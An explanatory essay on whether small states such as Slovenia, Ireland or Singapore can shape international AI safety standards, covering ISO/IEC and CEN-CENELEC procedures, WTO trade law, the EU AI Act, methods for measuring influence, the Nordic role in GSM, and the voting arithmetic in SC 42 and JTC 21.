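# Can small states shape international AI safety standards, or only adopt them?

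## What a small state is, and what an AI safety standard is

An international standard is a published document in which experts from many countries set out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. Shipping containers follow one, so a container loaded in Busan fits a crane in Rotterdam. Since 2018, a joint committee of two international organisations, ISO and IEC, has worked on standards for artificial intelligence. These cover, for example, how a company should look for the risks of an AI system and who in the company should be responsible for them. Companies don't have to follow these standards and governments don't have to adopt them, but many do because trade rules, European law and customers' contracts rely on standards.

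Slovenia, a country of about two million people, is a typical case. In 2026 its national standards body, SIST, issued *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. A committee with an American secretariat wrote the text, the European standards bodies adopted it, and SIST gave it a Slovenian number. Can a country of that size change such a text during drafting, or only adopt the result?

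Standards matter most where a law relies on them to fill in its details, as the EU's AI Act does. Outsiders find it hard to see how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

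### Which states count as small

The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations, usually defines a small state as a country with fewer than about ten million people. Singapore founded the group in 1992 with Barbados and Cabo Verde. According to *Small States*, by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it now has 108 members. That is more than half the countries in the UN.

The ten-million line is a convention, and other institutions draw it elsewhere. The World Bank (2023) puts it at 1.5 million people, which excludes Singapore, Norway, Ireland and Switzerland. The Bank does not apply its own line strictly. Its *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists Botswana and Bahrain as members of its Small States Forum but classifies them as not small. Sweden has slightly more than ten million people and Switzerland slightly fewer, but they face much the same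 choices.

For standards work, a country's wealth matters more than its population. A committee seat requires money for salaries and travel, and years of an engineer's time. Singapore, Norway, Ireland and Switzerland can pay for that, and they have universities and technology firms to recruit from. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and Cabo Verde about half a million, and both are far poorer than those four. The list of officers that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) published for its AI committee shows that in November 2024 Ireland and Switzerland each held a convenor's post, meaning one of their experts chaired a working group. No poor or very small state held one. Singapore's record in standards work is therefore weak evidence of what Cabo Verde could do.

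### What a standard is, and what it is not

An AI safety standard is a published technical document on how to test, manage or document the risks of AI systems. The people who write these standards tend to classify the work as "risk management" or "trustworthiness".

The usual legal definition of a standard comes from the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. It defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved and that is voluntary to follow. If a government makes compliance mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation", which is a kind of law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a declaration is a political promise that gives nobody a right to sue. For example, governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, and its force depends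 on whether they choose to keep their word.

A company's own safety policy differs from all of these because the company writes it and can change it. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company under the code must write its own "Safety and Security Framework" describing who in the firm handles risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

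The standard ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives 26 pages of guidance on managing the risks of AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). Any organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances. Because it is guidance, it has no list of requirements for an auditor to check.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a 51-page standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks through which an organisation runs its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and set up a process for assessing and treating risks. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the organisation must also assess what a system could do to individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse.

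Neither document contains a test that a model passes or fails. An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 checks that the company has a functioning procedure for judging risk, but the company makes the judgement. A country could therefore get all the wording it wanted in such a document and still have no say over how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

### Who writes them

- ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write standards for most industries and share the work on information technology. They operate through national standards bodies, such as NSAI in Ireland. Some of these are government offices and others are independent, as Kerry (2024), in *Small yards, big tents*, notes.
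- SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is their joint committee on AI and wrote both of the standards above. ISO gives its secretariat, the office that runs its business, as the American National Standards Institute. The work is slow: SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, three years before publication.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with members in 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up JTC 21, the joint committee that writes standards to support the AI Act. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
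- The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Kerry counts it among the four leading bodies for AI standards, with ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), earlier the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links government institutes that test AI models. It is not a standards body, though its members' testing methods may find their way into standards.
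- AI companies write their own safety policies, build the models that the standards concern, and send staff to the committees. Large multinationals supply the bulk of participants in standards work because they can afford teams of specialists, write Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

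The oldest route is through trade law. For example, a small government might require AI software in medical devices to go through a risk check before sale. Under Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, it must base that rule on a relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of one, if such a standard exists or is nearly finished. ISO/IEC 23894 is an obvious candidate. The government may depart from the standard only if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's goal, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

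If a government's rule serves a recognised purpose such as health and follows the standard, Article 2.5 requires other countries to presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise. If the rule departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, Article 2.9 requires the government to publish a notice, notify the other WTO members, supply the draft to those who ask, point out where it deviates if it can, and take written comments into account. Avoiding this extra work gives a ministry with two people working on AI a strong reason to adopt the standard.

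The treaty makes some allowance for limited resources. Article 2.6 obliges members to play a "full part" in preparing international standards, but only "within the limits of their resources". Article 12.4 excuses developing countries from using standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. Rich small states such as Norway and Singapore can hardly claim to lack resources, so their duty to use these standards is close to firm.

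Two things weaken this route. The duty arises only when a government regulates, so a country with no AI rules can ignore ISO without breaching the treaty. It is also unclear how well the treaty fits AI. Ko Young-no (고영노, 2026), a South Korean trade official, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the negotiators had tangible goods with fixed properties in mind, while AI mixes goods with services and keeps changing. The EU did notify its draft AI Act to the treaty's committee in 2021 (Locks, 2023), which suggests that it considered the treaty relevant. The duty seems firm for AI inside a device but doubtful for AI sold as an online service.

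Standards affect companies more directly under European law. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on some requirement of the AI Act, and JTC 21 drafts it. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows this "harmonised standard" has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the parts of the Act that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

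A company may ignore the standard, but it must then withdraw its product or prove compliance by some other, often costly, means, according to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in the *James Elliott Construction* case, that harmonised standards are "part of the law of the Union", yet standards bodies charge for copies. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to these texts, a decision Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls a landmark. A further judgment in April 2026 confirmed the need for access and, according to CEN and CENELEC (2026), left copyright protection unchanged.

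In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to wait for its standards, after CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI systems, those used in sensitive areas or built into regulated products, now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed standards among the reasons the compliance burden was heavier than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with later updates, the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Estonia's standards body, EVS, already offers a national edition of EN 18286.

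Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 42001 carries this presumption. JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged in February 2024 as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), but a European standard gains legal effect under the Act only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's quality-management duty and asked for a new text, which became EN 18286. So a small state can work for years on an ISO standard and then find that a different document governs the European market.

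No harmonised standard is in prospect yet for the most capable models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI. It instead points companies to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

This route also affects small states outside the EU. The 2026 regulation is headed "Text with EEA relevance", which marks it for extension to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These countries adopt the EU's single-market law without a vote in its Parliament or Council. But the standards bodies of Norway and Iceland belong to CEN and CENELEC, so those two countries can take part more directly in writing the standards than in making the law.

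A government can make a standard compulsory for bidders through public purchasing, without a new law. A health ministry, for example, can require bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The TBT Agreement leaves such specifications to a separate Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the governments that have joined it. A small state has good reason to copy an international standard in its tenders, since few suppliers will change their procedures for one small customer. Private companies impose standards on their suppliers in the same way.

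All these routes may involve certification, in which an independent body audits an organisation or product and attests in writing that it meets a standard. In accreditation, an authority, usually one per country, confirms that the certifier is competent. This system is still new for ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 agreed only in late 2022 to launch a ballot on a standard for certifiers. *ISO 42001 explained*, a page by DQS, which sells certification, describes accreditation as still being built.

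Lewis and colleagues explain that the AI Act lets companies certify themselves for most of the sensitive uses it lists, with remote biometric identification as the exception. AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, goes through the existing certification schemes. Those schemes use "notified bodies", which are private or public organisations that a national authority has assessed and approved.

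Countries also accept foreign certificates more readily when an accredited body issued them. Under Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, countries should accept one another's test and certification results whenever possible, and accreditation counts as a sign of competence. Exporters in a state with no accredited certifier have to hire one abroad. Ireland, which has a large medical device industry, has its own notified body.

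## How to tell shaping a standard from adopting one

Slovenia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 when its standards body, SIST, gave the standard a Slovenian number, and anyone can confirm this in a catalogue. Shaping is harder to confirm, because ISO does not credit clauses to countries and several delegations may have asked for the same sentence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to bring a decision into line with its preferences. A state that got a clause it wanted has therefore shown influence only if its efforts helped to put the clause there.

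Five questions, asked in this order, help to sort the cases:

1. Did the state propose or draft something? A new project, a clause or a request to delete a clause all count. Attending meetings and voting on the finished text do not.
2. Is it in the final text? Drafts change over several years, so the published version is the one to check. If the state wanted something removed, the thing to look for is its absence.
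3. Would it have been there without that state? Other delegations may have asked for the same thing, or the committee may have been heading there already.
4. Did a larger party want something else? If it did and the small state's wording survived, the evidence is much stronger.
5. Does anyone use the result? Regulators may cite it, buyers may demand it, or companies may work to it.

A state that proposed nothing, or whose proposal was dropped, did not shape the text. If its proposed clause would have appeared anyway, the state only agreed with the outcome. A small state can shape a standard without opposition from larger parties, for example by doing useful work that nobody else wanted to do, but this is weak evidence of how it would fare in a dispute. If nobody uses the standard, the state's influence is limited to the text.

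### Three ways to measure influence

Dür was writing about lobby groups in the EU, but the three research methods he reviews also suit countries on a committee.

In process tracing, a researcher follows the chain of events from what a party wanted to whom it approached, how those people reacted and what changed. For a standard, that means reading successive drafts and minutes and interviewing participants. If the record has gaps, the researcher may mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence. The researcher may also mistake activity for influence, since a delegation that files forty comments looks more influential than one whose single suggestion everybody accepted at the start.

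It is hard to tell whether a country shaped an AI standard or only adopted it. In *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights*, Tripathi (2025) notes that many negotiations are closed to the public and that technical documents are often private or expensive. Tripathi had to infer some countries' positions from press reports and policy briefs.

Preference attainment compares what a party wanted with what it got, without tracing how the decision was made. One version, which Dür takes from a study of 15 European Commission proposals, measures how far the decision moved towards the party's goal. If *g* is the goal, *s* the starting point and *f* the final outcome, the score is |*g* − *s*| − |*g* − *f*|. For example, if a draft standard requires companies to test for three kinds of misuse, a small state wants seven, and the published version requires six, the state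 scores |7 − 3| − |7 − 6| = 3.

A large state that also wanted seven scores 3 as well, so a small state that asks for what a large one already wants will look powerful on this measure. The method can also miss influence. If the small state was content with three and held off a push to cut the number to zero, it scores nothing. A simple success rate also ignores how much each issue matters. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on only 20% of issues, which may be all the issues it cares about. A country with two delegates is likely to show the same pattern.

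The method works on a large scale. According to scilog's *The single market of interests*, Dür and colleagues later compared what more than 1,000 interest groups wanted with what happened to 70 Commission proposals. Nobody has a comparable data set for countries and AI standards.

The simplest way to assess influence is to ask participants to rate themselves or one another, or to ask outside experts to rate them all. Researchers call this method attributed influence. It can capture informal persuasion that leaves no written record, but it measures perceptions. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. A national standards body also has reason to exaggerate its influence, because it has to justify its travel budget to a ministry.

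Dür advises combining methods, because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. A standard's drafts and minutes can show what a state proposed and what survived. Other parties' opening positions help establish whether a clause would have appeared anyway. Testimony is most convincing when it comes from someone who wanted a different result.

### What theory predicts

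In a 1991 article on global communications, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner gave small states little reason for hope. He argued that countries can usually find workable arrangements but disagree over which to choose, and that their interests and relative power explain the result. The arrangements they choose among lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without another doing worse.

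Several designs of electrical plug work, for example, and using a single one would help trade, but whichever country's design was chosen, the other countries would have to replace their sockets. According to Krasner, a small state gets its way when powerful states agree with it or do not care.

In 1999, the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli described standard-setting as a search by engineers for the best technical answer, in which nationality hardly matters. If they are right, an expert from a small country could supply that answer as well as anyone. But someone else could have supplied it too, so it is hard to show that the small country made a difference.

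Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, proposed a third explanation, "institutional complementarity". They argued that firms gain an advantage when their country's standard-setting system fits the one at ISO and IEC, and that this fit is largely a historical accident.

ISO's procedure, which *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes in detail, favours delegations that hear about a project early and speak with one voice. A committee settles the scope of a standard before the details, and it does not reopen a finished stage unless members reject the draft outright. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and an objection needs a technical reason. Most European countries have a single national standards body that passes on news and settles a national position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations, which treat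 news of international projects as something to sell to their members.

To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in 2001 and 2002. The survey covered five industries (chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel) in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. About 32% responded, giving 1,385 replies.

| | US firms | European firms |
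|---|---|---|
| Usually hear of a new international standard at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry, the last chance to change it | under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to step in | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Call (early) involvement important or very important to success | 73% | 79% |
| Think standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |

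European firms were 6.9 percentage points more likely than otherwise identical American firms to be "often" involved in drafting. Company size made no difference once Büthe and Mattli controlled for factors such as exports and the cost of switching to the new standard. Few European or American firms asked their governments for help.

These results are encouraging for countries like Ireland and Norway, because a country doesn't have to be large to organise early information and a single position. But the survey is limited evidence about small states. Sweden, which then had just under nine million people, was the only one included, and the published comparison pools it with Germany, Spain and the UK. Germany also has a single national body, so a small state that organises itself well would only catch up with Germany. The survey also relies on firms' own accounts of their success, so it measures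 attributed influence and has all the faults of that measure. Büthe and Mattli also expect poorer countries to play a much smaller part.

Governments are also probably less marginal in AI than they were in steel and rubber. Büthe and Mattli wrote in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), their summary of a later book, that states play little role in these bodies. But *The Politics of International Standardization*, a more recent dissertation on ISO, found that political, economic and strategic factors drive the work there. Tripathi describes China sending large delegations and placing officials in key committee posts. Krasner's account probably fits AI better than it fit medical devices in 2001.

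Political scientists who study small states focus more on how these states can offset their disadvantages. Baldur Thorhallsson, who studied small EU members, found that their administrations concentrate on a few subjects and make up for thin staffing by working informally and flexibly. Diana Panke argued that small delegations can compensate for their size by choosing their issues and persuading others with good technical arguments. A reputation for competence or neutrality makes those arguments easier to accept.

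Tom Long argues that a small state has more room to act when its wishes are close to those of the large state, when the large state cares little about the issue, or when people inside the large state disagree. The last condition mattered in the design of Europe's mobile phones.

### The Nordic phone network and GSM

Four Nordic public telephone operators spent the 1970s designing a shared mobile phone system, NMT, which opened in 1981. Subscribers could use the same phone across the Nordic countries, while most of the rest of Europe had incompatible national systems. In 1982 the Nordic countries, each with fewer than ten million people, and the larger Netherlands, with about 14 million, proposed that Europe build a common system. This led to GSM, the digital standard that spread around the world in the 1990s.

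They almost certainly proposed and drafted something. They took the idea to CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, which set up a working group called Groupe Spécial Mobile. Sweden immediately offered Thomas Haug, who had run the Nordic project, as chairman, according to *End of Franco-British cooperation*, a chapter in the company history of the equipment maker Ericsson.

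Haug invited the Nordic and Dutch agencies to two informal meetings before the group began its work. Ericsson's *The Nordic advantage* describes how they drew up a plan of action, based heavily on NMT, which CEPT's harmonisation committee adopted in November 1982. Haug also narrowed the group's task to delivering an outline of the system by 1986 instead of a finished proposal, leaving enough time to develop a digital design.

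Much of what the Nordic operators wanted is in the final text. The main dispute was over how phones should share the radio spectrum. In both designs, phones took turns in very short time slots, but one used many narrow channels and the other a few wide ones. Wide channels suited big cities but were uneconomical in thinly populated areas, as Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband* explains. The Nordic operators wanted to cover everybody, and the narrow design won.

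But the Nordic countries did not get everything they wanted. Ericsson's *All agreed* records that the group accepted a French signal-processing method in place of the Nordic one. France also insisted on frequency hopping, in which a call jumps between channels to avoid interference. Dupuis (2007), in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*, thinks that without it, a rival technology would soon have replaced GSM. Dupuis led the French delegation, so national pride may have influenced his view. Operators and manufacturers then spent three years writing about 6,000 pages of detailed specifications.

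What the large countries did on their own is the best evidence of whether Europe would have had a common system without the Nordic and Dutch proposal. France and the UK had tried to agree on a system and failed. In July 1983 France and Germany agreed to launch a joint analogue network that could run for 15 years, but they abandoned it by the spring of 1984. Ericsson's *Power politics* attributes this to weak proposals from industry and to the GSM group's more ambitious plan. Without that group, the two countries might have salvaged their joint network or built separate ones.

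They would have used scarce spectrum to do so. CEPT's *Recommendation T/R 75-02* (1991) describes the frequencies around 900 MHz as the only band then available in most member countries for the expected growth. But the European Community also wanted one system and might have pushed for it later. Without the proposal, Europe probably would not have had a common digital system as early as it did. The proposal's effect on the choice of narrow channels is less clear, because many other countries also preferred them.

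At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, 13 of the 15 countries present supported the narrow design. France and Germany, both larger than any Nordic country, held out for the wide one, in which the company Alcatel had a stake (Ericsson, *ERA's proposal*). Krasner's theory would predict trouble for the Nordic side, but the UK and Italy also supported the narrow design. The opposition was also divided. French and German engineers preferred narrow channels while their superiors preferred wide ones, according to the chairman's slides (Haug, 2007, *The Road To GSM*). Field trials in Paris had already favoured the narrow design. Germany and then France accepted it within three months.

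As for use, Företagskällan, a Swedish business history site, puts GSM and its successors on 80% of the world's mobile phones.

GSM passes all five questions, though with some doubt about what would have happened otherwise. Part of that doubt comes from the witnesses, since Haug chaired the group and Ericsson sold equipment for the winning design. Dupuis, who sat on the opposing side, confirms that the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed the group, but credits France, Germany, Italy and the UK with the "decisive contributions" to the choice of technology and to the political agreement. This suggests that the small states started the work and set much of its direction, but that the large ones had to accept the result before it could succeed.

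### What AI shares with GSM

Some of the conditions are the same. Committees are still writing most AI safety standards, so a country can join early. They decide by consensus and expect technical reasons, which favours a delegation with a good engineer. Experts from large countries do not always agree with their own governments or companies.

Other, probably more important, conditions are missing. The Nordic operators had a working network with paying customers and could explain how they had solved problems that came up. No small state has comparable experience of building frontier models. The operators were also state monopolies that wrote the standard and then bought the equipment, so their agreement created a market. A government that helps to write an AI safety standard usually has no comparable purchasing power over the companies that build the models. Ericsson and Nokia also supported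 the Nordic side by developing equipment.

Countries also had more reason to agree on a mobile phone standard than on AI safety standards. There was one free band of radio spectrum, and a phone that crosses a border has to work with the network on the other side, whereas an AI company can follow one risk procedure in Europe and another in Asia without anything breaking. Engineers could also test rival radios in Paris by measuring voice quality and use of spectrum, while experts in AI safety still argue about what a good test result would be.

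Given these differences, it may make sense to look for influence in narrower contributions, such as a test method that a small team can build and demonstrate itself. Singapore is attempting this through its work on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a project on testing generative AI.

### Why hosting and signing are not enough

CEPT set up the GSM group at a meeting in Vienna, but the credit for the idea goes to the countries that proposed it, and Austria was not one of them. Haug's chairmanship helped the Nordic side more than hosting could have, because it let him organise the early drafting. A host can gain influence in the same way by writing the agenda or the first draft, but then the evidence of its influence is what it wrote.

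Signatures need the same careful interpretation. On 19 May 1987, ministers signed a declaration in Bonn in support of GSM. According to the company history, ministers or representatives of 15 countries signed, but the British copy, in the Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*, names four signatories, from France, Germany, Italy and the UK, and Dupuis also counts four. The GSM group had already done the technical work on narrow channels, and the declaration confirmed that choice. The declaration mattered because France and Germany had been the obstacle, so a signature from a small country that already agreed would have changed very little.

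Four months later, operators signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising to build their next networks on the common standard and to open them in 1991, which assured manufacturers that they would have customers. Such a commitment is good evidence that a standard will be used, but it does not show who shaped the text.

Writers on small states and AI often skip these distinctions. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore university, lists Singapore's partnerships and launches, including the Singapore Consensus on AI safety and a playbook for small states launched with Rwanda, as signs that the country plays a key role in global AI governance. These may well have mattered, but showing that they shaped a standard would require finding a clause that came from them and checking whether it would have been included anyway. The same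 test applies to the September 2026 Call that Norway and Finland launched. Proposing a declaration shows initiative, but any effect on a standard would have to appear in that standard's text.

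## Where the standards are written and what one vote is worth

Suppose Finland wants an international standard for testing chatbots in languages with few speakers. The obvious place to propose it is SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. Its projects follow the *Directives*, a joint rulebook that sets out each stage and the votes it requires (ISO/IEC, 2026). One of the main changes in the 2026 edition is that every project must belong to a working group (ISO, 2026).

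### From proposal to publication

To propose a standard, Finland's national standards body fills in a form explaining the need, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. SC 42's P-members, the countries that have committed to participate actively, then vote by correspondence. At least five of the countries that vote yes must also name experts, and Finland can be one of the five. Committees with 16 or fewer P-members need only four. If Finland wins the vote but finds too few experts, it can ask for another four weeks to recruit them.

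Experts in a working group write a working draft. When they agree on it, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft, and countries comment. Most of the bargaining between countries should happen at this stage. The committee has to answer every comment, but it doesn't have to accept any. The chair decides whether there is consensus, and a country that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing but no veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle it.

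The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and puts a final draft to the vote. Countries can only accept or reject that draft, because the rules forbid technical changes after this point.

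| Stage | Time for replies | What the text needs |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | 12 weeks (8 at the shortest) | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from five P-members |
| Working draft | No fixed period | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
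| Final draft | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |

Abstentions do not count in any of these votes. The usual reply periods add up to 38 weeks, and the drafting takes much longer. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

When a subject is "still under development", as most AI safety testing is, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements just as a standard does. The project still needs a proposal vote and experts from five countries, but it can skip the committee draft and has no enquiry. The working draft goes to a single eight-week ballot, where it needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. This is probably the quicker way for a small country with one good test method to get it published. A Technical Specification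 is less secure than a standard, though, because ISO and IEC allow competing ones on the same subject.

### One vote among 49

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, its ISO page listed 31 P-members and 16 O-members (observing countries). A 2024 membership list had 39 P-members, about eleven of them with fewer than ten million people. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 48 P-members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) has the latest figures, 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025.

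Every P-member has one vote, so Ireland's counts for as much as China's. If all 49 voted, a text would need 33 votes in favour.

Blocking an enquiry draft takes fewer votes because the draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If only the 49 P-members voted, 13 votes against would be enough. If all 26 O-members also voted yes, 13 would be well under a quarter, and 17 P-members would have to vote against the draft to keep it from getting a two-thirds majority of P-members. Blocking a Technical Specification also takes 17, because the quarter rule does not apply to it.

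Eleven small states voting together would be 22 votes short of passing a text and two to six short of blocking an enquiry draft. SC 42 has gained ten P-members since the 2024 list. If two or three of the new members are small states, the group might already have enough votes to block a draft when few outsiders vote.

Small states are unlikely ever to vote as a bloc, since Singapore and Ireland, for example, have no particular reason to agree about AI. A blocking vote also does little for a country that wants a clause added, because it can send the text back to the committee but somebody still has to write it.

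Each vote counts for more when fewer countries vote. If 30 P-members vote and no one else does, a draft needs 23 votes in favour to pass, because eight votes against, more than a quarter of the total, would block it.

### Europe counts people as well as countries

JTC 21, the European committee, works under different rules. CEN-CENELEC (2026) give every member one vote on routine business but weight votes on whether to approve a European standard.

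Under CEN's formula, a draft needs the support of at least 55% of the countries that vote, and those countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC's formula requires a simple majority of countries and at least 71% of the weighted points, with 29 points for each of the largest members and three for each of the smallest. One of the two organisations leads on each JTC 21 text, and the leader's formula applies.

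When the European Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all 34 members and, separately, those of the 29 members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Since 9 July 2023, an EU regulation has reserved decisions on this work for the EEA's national bodies (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). If the EEA members approve a draft, it passes however the other members vote.

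If a draft passes the vote of all members but not the vote of the EEA members, the result is "pending". According to CEN's *Voting policy*, the committee should then discuss it within two weeks. If the Technical Board, which oversees the committees, cannot agree either, its EEA members settle the question by weighted vote. Switzerland, with nine million people, therefore takes part in JTC 21 but cannot swing a decision on an AI Act standard, while Iceland, an EEA member with 400,000 people, can at least in principle.

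| | Germany | Luxembourg | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the count of countries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Population in CEN's table (millions) | 83.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Share of the population of all 34 members | 13.3% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Share of the population of the 29 EEA members | 18.3% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Points in CENELEC's weighting | 29 | 4 | 3 |

If all 29 EEA members vote under CEN's formula and Luxembourg switches from yes to no, the share of countries in favour drops by 3.4 percentage points and the share of population by 0.15. If Germany switches instead, the share of countries drops by the same amount, but the share of population drops by 18.3 points. By population, Germany's vote has about 123 times the weight of Luxembourg's and 145 times that of Malta's. The gap is much smaller under CENELEC's weighting, where Germany's vote has about seven times the weight of Luxembourg's and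 ten times that of Malta's.

Seventeen of the 29 EEA members have fewer than ten million people. They make up 59% of the countries, enough for CEN's 55% test, but only 15% of the population, well short of the 65% also required. They are much better placed to block a draft. If 14 of them voted no, only 52% of the countries would be in favour, and the draft would fail unless some of the 14 dropped their opposition in the Technical Board. Under CENELEC's weighting, the 17 have 32% of the points, and more than 29% is enough to block a draft.

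Large countries need far fewer partners. Germany and France together have 33.3% of the EEA's population, and blocking a draft takes more than 35%. Adding Austria, with 9.2 million people, would put them over that threshold, but adding Malta would not. So the larger small states can help a big country that is a few million people short, while the very small ones matter mainly in the count of countries.

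Once a European standard passes, all members normally have to implement it, including those that voted against it. If it passed only on the count of EEA votes, members outside the EEA don't have to implement it unless they voted for it. A country can also ask for a deviation if its own law conflicts with the standard. While a standard is being developed, members promise not to publish a conflicting national one. ISO members, by contrast, have the right to adopt an ISO standard but no duty to.

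The two systems sometimes overlap. SC 42's 2025 plan included a joint ballot with JTC 21 on a Technical Specification about AI in safety functions, so European countries had a say on the same text in both committees.

### Other ways in

The ITU is the easiest body to enter. Its members include 194 states, nearly every country, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It generally works by consensus. Cabo Verde has a seat there as a member state, whereas in SC 42 it would have to sign up for the work and keep doing it. But the ITU's strength is in telecommunications, and a country that participates only in the ITU has little direct influence on the management and testing standards that SC 42 writes.

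The Network, the group of government institutes that test AI models, had ten founding members in 2024, and Singapore was the only small state among them. The European Commission was also a founder, which gives small EU countries some indirect representation. The Network does not vote on standards, so membership is useful for the shared testing work.

A company or university can usually join an industry consortium by paying a fee. Some consortia have a surprisingly good position in SC 42. The committee's ISO page lists MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, as a "category A" liaison, along with the Partnership on AI, Consumers International and the European Commission.

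Organisations in this category can propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups, but they cannot vote. An O-member country can comment, attend meetings and vote on enquiry drafts, but only P-members and liaison organisations can appoint working-group experts. MLCommons therefore has better access to the drafting than any of SC 42's 26 O-member countries. A small state that can't keep up P-membership might get further through a university or company that belongs to such a consortium, if the consortium wants the same thing.

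### Why drafting matters more than voting

SC 42 rarely seems to settle arguments by vote at its meetings. Its October 2024 plenary in Versailles passed 34 resolutions, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes only the exceptions to unanimity. This is weak evidence about the standards themselves, because plenaries deal largely with committee business such as new projects and joint groups, and countries vote on the texts of the standards later, by correspondence.

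The procedure gives a better reason to think that drafting matters more than voting. The country that proposes a project normally supplies the first text and nominates the project leader. A few experts then work on the text for months before other countries have to take a position. Those countries have 12 weeks to study the enquiry draft, which the group may have worked on for a year or two. Their comments usually go back to the same working group, so the people who wrote a clause often decide what to do about objections to it. By the final ballot, it is too late to make substantive changes.

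Suppose Finland votes against an enquiry draft because its chatbot tests are only in English. Finland's vote is one of 49, and the draft probably passes. If a Finnish expert had been in the working group a year earlier, they might have got a sentence about other languages added without a vote.

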